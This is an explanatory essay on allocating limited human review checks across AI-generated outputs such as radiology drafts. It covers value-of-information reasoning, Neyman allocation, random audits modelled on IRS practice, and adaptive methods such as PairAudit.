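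The plan depends on the first few seconds of a check being useful. If it takes a minute to open the scan and find the right images, a 46-second check will find nothing. The reviewer would then find the most errors per minute by opening only some of the typical-looking outputs and spending about 2.7 minutes on each.

Returns also diminish as a reviewer works down the list. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies a policy in which software decides the clear cases and people decide the uncertain ones. If the software gives a probability p that the answer is "yes", it is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. People should therefore review the cases nearest 50% to get the most answers right.

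Muric and Minton applied the method to their own system for matching records. Reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs raised the expected F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false matches) above 0.985. Reviewing almost 5% raised it only to about 0.99.

But Muric and Minton didn't have the correct answers for these records. They calculated the scores by assuming that the software's probabilities were accurate and that reviewers never made mistakes. If the software was confidently wrong about some pairs, the calculation would count them as correct, and reviewers who followed it would skip them. Agarwal and colleagues' policy of leaving confident cases to the AI had better support, because they had calibrated the AI's confidence against known answers.

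### Checks that can't change the decision

A check can tell a reviewer something new and still be worthless if the reviewer would make the same decision anyway. Suppose an AI estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia. A radiologist's reading would raise this to 60% a quarter of the time and lower it to 20% otherwise. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the doctor should treat the patient only if the chance is above 50%. The reading then raises the chance of a correct decision from 70% to 75%. But if missing pneumonia is five times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat whenever the chance is above one in six. Even 20% is above that, so the doctor will treat this patient whatever the radiologist finds.

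Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from keeping the AI's decision after learning what the person thinks. They used this result to choose which chest X-rays a radiologist should review, and tested it on 500 X-rays with an image classifier and five radiologists. Each radiologist had judged five conditions, giving 25 combinations of reader and condition. For each radiologist, they treated the majority view of the other four as the correct answer.

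When both kinds of mistake were equally bad and radiologists could review 20% of the cases, choosing cases by this value raised the share of correct decisions by 16.4 percentage points. Choosing the cases nearest the decision threshold raised it by 14.4 points, and choosing at random raised it by 7.6. Looking for cases where the radiologist knew something the classifier didn't, without considering whether that knowledge would change the decision, raised it by only 9.2 points.

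When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, however, review brought almost no benefit under any method. Shah and colleagues looked at the tenth of cases in which the classifier and the radiologist disagreed most, and estimated that in 97% of them the radiologist's opinion would not have justified a different decision.

A reviewer starts out nearly sure that a typical-looking output is right. If a quick look can raise the estimated chance of an error from 4% to at most 20%, and approving a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, the reviewer will approve the output anyway. A check has to be thorough enough to produce strong evidence if it is to change that decision, which is another reason to check a few typical-looking outputs properly instead of glancing at them all.

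The method needs good estimates of what the AI and the reader each know. Shah and colleagues deliberately distorted those estimates in simulations, and in some settings the method then assigned a value to between 23% and 51% of the worthless checks. They also left out review time and kept the penalties for mistakes fixed.

### Errors that the reviewer can repair

Finding an error helps most when the reviewer can also correct it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a ranking that accounts for this. It multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could fix it and by how serious the error would be, then divides by the cost of review.

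The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. The researchers had inserted errors into half of the answers, such as a changed number or an overstated conclusion. Each method selected 144 answers for review. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both caught about 40% of the wrong answers, the most that 144 reviews could catch. But fixed rules could use the evidence to repair about 102 of the errors caught by the review-value ranking, compared with about 43 for risk alone. Ranking by review value therefore left 72% of the wrong answers unrepaired, instead of the 88% left by risk alone.

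Weighting each error by its assumed seriousness improved the result, but it also raised the share left unreviewed from 55% to 67%. Park and colleagues gave a wrong number a seriousness of 1 and a repair score of 1, and a wrong conclusion a seriousness of 3 and a repair score of 0.2. Multiplying the two scores ranked a wrong number (1 × 1 = 1) above a wrong conclusion (3 × 0.2 = 0.6) of the same risk. In one run, this ranking led to review of 93% of the wrong numbers and none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied.

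The test shows that two queues can catch the same number of errors but leave users with quite different ones. When the researchers varied the share of wrong answers from 5% to 30%, ranking by review value left fewer of them unrepaired every time. But the repair scores were the researchers' own judgements, and raising them all by 0.2 removed the advantage. The test also assumed that every review took equally long, and it didn't count the benefit of blocking a bad conclusion that the reviewer couldn't rewrite.

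A radiologist can easily correct a wrong nodule width after measuring the nodule, or a missed fused kidney after seeing it. Typical-looking errors like these are seldom hard to fix, so a hospital should give more weight to how serious they are and whether anyone else would notice them.

### Checking part of an output

Reviewers can also save time by checking only some of the statements in an output. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Language models rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of its evidence. With human judgements of three well-chosen aspects added, these ratings predicted the paper's average review score almost as well as with human judgements of all ten.

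The best aspects to check were those where human judgements varied in ways that the AI's scores didn't track, and where that variation affected the final score. A large gap between the AI's scores and people's was not enough to make an aspect worth checking, because if an AI is always too generous by the same amount, a simple correction fixes it without any checking. Human checking adds much more when an AI gives nearly every paper the same score.

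A model that writes "two normal kidneys" for every patient is an extreme case. Whether a radiologist should always check that sentence depends on how much the patients' kidneys vary and how much an error would matter. Always checking would be a good choice before kidney surgery but a poor one for a scan of a broken wrist.

Tan and colleagues used another language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, rather than asking reviewers to judge chosen aspects. They warn that this probably made the predictions look better than they would be in practice.

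### Measuring errors requires a different division

A reviewer who wants to estimate how many errors a batch contains, rather than catch them, should divide the checks differently, because a check is then useful for what it reveals about the unchecked outputs.

Suppose a group has N outputs, of which a fraction p are wrong, and the reviewer checks n of them at random. Ignoring a small correction for checking a large part of a group, the variance of the estimated number of errors in the group is

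N² × p(1 − p) / n

One more check reduces this by about N² × p(1 − p) / n². For the most precise estimate of the total, the reviewer should make this reduction equal in every group, which means that

n is proportional to N × √(p(1 − p))

This rule is called *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Each group's share of the checks is proportional to its size multiplied by its spread, which for right-or-wrong results is √(p(1 − p)). That product is 950 × 0.196 ≈ 186 for the typical-looking outputs and 50 × 0.490 ≈ 24 for the odd ones, so about 88% of the checks should go to typical-looking outputs.

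| Use of 100 checks | Odd | Typical | Errors caught | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd outputs, then random typical ones | 50 | 50 | 22 | 26 |
| Entirely random | about 5 | about 95 | 5.8 | 22 |
| Neyman allocation | 12 | 88 | 8.3 | 20 |

The true total is 58. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate but catches less than half as many errors as the plan that starts with the odd outputs. That plan measures errors nearly as well if the reviewer chooses the 50 typical-looking outputs at random.

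In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing a review budget across language models' answers. They grouped each model's answers by its stated confidence, then simulated people checking a random sample from each group. GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 checks, the typical error in estimating that accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, 2.5 points when the checks were proportional to group size, and 2.4 points under Neyman allocation.

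Equal division did badly because most answers fell into a few groups, while many of the checks went to small groups. The models' stated confidence was often far too high, but this didn't bias the estimates, because the researchers used it only to sort the answers. An organisation can likewise sort outputs by how odd they look without assuming that odd ones are more likely to be wrong. The simulation assumed that people mark every answer correctly, which was easy to arrange for multiple-choice questions.

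### When nobody knows the error rates

Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the reviewer is trying to find out. A cautious reviewer can use the worst plausible rates instead. The spread is greatest when half of the outputs are wrong, so someone who knows nothing about either group should assume a rate of 50% for both. The spreads are then equal, so the checks are divided by group size and 95% go to typical-looking outputs. Choi and colleagues show that this division also gives the strongest guarantee available from a standard worst-case bound on the error.

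Partial knowledge of the error rates only slightly lowers the share of measurement checks that should go to typical-looking outputs. If the reviewer knows that 40% of odd outputs are wrong and thinks the rate for typical-looking ones could be as high as 10%, that share is about 92%. If the reviewer has instead checked ten typical-looking outputs and found no errors, their error rate could still be as high as about 26%, and the share would be about 94%.

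Uncertainty about error rates can also change which outputs to check first to catch errors. With the unequal losses and times from the earlier table, checking a typical output was worth 0.02 per minute and checking an odd one 0.05. If 26% of typical-looking outputs were wrong, checking one would be worth 0.13 per minute, so typical outputs should come first. Laplace's rule gives an estimated error rate of 1 in 12 after ten clean checks. At that rate, checking a typical output would be worth 0.042 per minute, so odd outputs should still come first.

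A reviewer who wants to prevent the most harm on average in this batch should use the estimate of 1 in 12. Planning for the worst plausible rate makes more sense if a missed error could do severe and permanent damage, or early on, when the results will guide many later batches. If that rate is too high, the extra checks will soon show it, but a reviewer who assumes too low a rate will skip the checks that would reveal the mistake.

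### Why the budget needs a random part

With 100 checks, the reviewer in the example can open all 50 odd outputs and still have 50 checks left for a random sample of the rest. With only 50 checks, a reviewer who opens every odd output catches 20 errors but learns nothing about the 950 typical-looking outputs. If the reviewer moves ten of those checks to a random audit of typical-looking outputs, they miss four errors among the odd outputs on average and find only 0.4 among the typical-looking ones. They therefore catch 3.6 fewer errors in this batch, so the audit is worthwhile only if what they learn will prevent more than 3.6 errors later.

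Tax authorities have long faced this problem. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses targeted audits to recover unpaid tax and a separate random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used IRS data from 2006 to 2014 to simulate ways of serving both purposes with 600 audits a year.

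| Way of choosing returns | Tax recovered | Average error in estimated misreporting | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with about 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| By chance, with riskier returns likelier | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

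Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the error in the estimate by more than half and gave up about 5% of the money, a loss small enough to be due to chance. The method in the third row gives every return some chance of selection, with a higher chance for riskier ones, instead of using a separate random sample. It then gives more weight to results from returns that were unlikely to be chosen. Its estimates were right on average but varied widely between simulations.

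A reviewer can use hunches to check drafts that seem suspicious at a higher rate, and the same weighting keeps this from biasing the estimate. Suppose 200 of the typical-looking drafts seem slightly suspicious and 750 don't. The reviewer checks 20 of the suspicious drafts and 30 of the others, chosen at random within each set. Each error found in the suspicious set then counts as ten, because the reviewer checked one in ten of those drafts, and each error found in the other set counts as 25, because the reviewer checked one in 25.

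### How large should the random audit be?

The value of an audit is how much it improves later decisions. Suppose a hospital thinks either 1% or 10% of its typical-looking drafts are wrong, with both rates equally likely. An error does $30 of damage, a check costs $1 and always finds the error, and the hospital expects 10,000 more of these drafts. If the rate is 10%, checking them all saves $20,000 after costs. If it is 1%, checking them all loses $7,000, so the hospital should check none.

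Without an audit, the hospital's best choice is to check everything, which gains $6,500 on average. If it knew the true rate, it would gain $10,000 on average. Knowing the rate exactly is therefore worth $3,500, and an audit can provide part of that value.

| Random checks | Average gain from using the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | $0 |
| 20 | $1,650 |
| 50 | $2,850 |
| 100 | $3,360 |
| 200 | $3,490 |

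Auditing ten drafts is worth nothing, because even if all ten were clean, a 10% error rate would still be likely enough to justify checking everything. Larger audits bring large gains at first, then smaller ones. Going from 50 to 100 drafts adds about $10 per extra check, but going from 100 to 200 adds only about $1.35, barely more than a check costs. Auditing between 100 and 200 drafts is therefore about right.

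If the hospital expected only 1,000 more drafts, every gain would be a tenth as large, and the hospital should stop somewhere between 50 and 100 checks. The audit should therefore be a larger fraction of a small workload than of a large one. An audit is also worth more when the hospital is nearly undecided, and worth nothing if no plausible result would change its decision.

The error rate may change when the developer updates the model or the hospital starts to see different patients, so one large audit isn't enough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which is about whether researchers still understand work that AI has done for them, recommends making some audits random or stratified so that an organisation can follow trends. It calculates that if 25% of the work would fail, 17 audits per quarter would have a 99% chance of revealing at least one failure.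 If the failure rate were 4%, as it is among the typical-looking outputs in the example, the same 17 audits would find nothing about half of the time.

### Moving checks as results arrive

A reviewer can adjust the division as results come in, sending the next checks to the group where they seem most useful. But a run of luck can lead the reviewer to stop checking a group too early. If the first ten typical-looking outputs are all correct, the estimated error rate and spread are both zero, and a reviewer who applied Neyman allocation to those estimates would give the group no more checks.

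Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, avoid this by acting as though each group is more variable than it has looked so far, with a larger allowance for groups that have had few checks. The next check goes to the group with the highest value of

importance × cautious estimate of the variance / (cost of a check × number of checks so far²)

A group that has had few checks gets a large allowance, so the method soon assigns it more checks. Those checks either reveal errors or shrink the allowance. Ye and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows, the method's results approach those of someone who knew every group's variance from the start.

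In simulations with 100 groups, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than equal division to reach the same accuracy. On real data from a 68-question survey, where a language model had predicted each person's answers, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. Equal division was more accurate on the survey data when there were fewer than about 1,650 human answers in total (24 per question).

The poor results with small budgets came mainly from questions with only two possible answers. When the first few people happened to agree, the method underestimated how much opinions varied and collected too few further answers. Checks that find an output either right or wrong also have only two possible results, and errors in typical-looking outputs are uncommon, so a reviewer is especially likely to find no errors in the first few checks and stop too early. A sensible precaution is to set a minimum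 number of random checks for each group before moving effort elsewhere.

Ye and colleagues also gave the questions different importance and costs, and in some of these tests the method's error was up to 40% lower than with equal division. But the weights and costs were invented. The survey also had no wrong answers to catch, so the study supports using the method for measurement but provides little evidence about whether it prevents harm.

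### Testing a new target before adopting it

*PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) applies gradual adjustment to catching errors in software that detects attacks on computer networks. Such software may label an attack harmless with high confidence if that kind of attack was missing from its training data. A person who reviews only cases where the software's confidence is low will never see these errors.

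The method proposes replacing up to a third of the usual queue of uncertain cases. The replacements are cases whose predictions seem unusual given the predictions for the devices they connect to, with priority for cases that the software has labelled harmless. Reviewers first check a random set of pairs, each made up of a proposed case and the case it would replace. If the results indicate at least a 95% chance that the remaining replacements will catch more errors, the reviewers make them. If the chance is below 5%, they keep most of the original queue.

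Tao and Jiang tested this with labelled data, leaving one kind of attack out of the software's training data. Reviewers could check 10% of the cases, and the paired reviews counted towards that limit.

| Test | Errors corrected, uncertain cases only | Errors corrected with PairAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers attack | 225 | 328 |
| Hulk attack | 1,098 | 1,887 |
| RDOS attack | 440 | 781 |
| XSS attack | 383 | 463 |
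| Control with a harmful exchange | 1,120 | 1,097 |

Deciding to make the exchange took only 5% to 7% of the review budget. For the control in the last row, making the proposed exchange without a test would have cut the number of corrected errors to 863. The paired reviews showed that the exchange was harmful after 66 checks, so only about 23 corrections were lost.

A hospital could try the same thing with typical-looking drafts. If it suspects that the AI does badly on patients who have had surgery, its radiologists could review a few dozen typical-looking drafts for those patients and compare them with the least odd drafts in the usual queue. They would shift review time to the surgery patients' drafts only if those contained more errors that matter.

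Choosing cases with an older score, which compares each case with known examples, corrected more errors than PairAudit for the Hulk and XSS attacks, but did worse than reviewing the uncertain cases for the other two. Tao and Jiang chose the four tasks after the fact, so PairAudit's average benefit elsewhere may be smaller. They treated every error as equally serious and every review as equally long, which leaves out most of the factors that reversed the order in the earlier example.

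The simulated reviewers also never made a mistake. Real reviewers would probably miss more errors in cases that look harmless than in cases that look uncertain. The paired reviews would then undercount errors among the proposed cases, and the hospital might reject a change that would have helped. To guard against this, reviewers should check both cases in a pair equally thoroughly, without knowing which one came from the usual queue.
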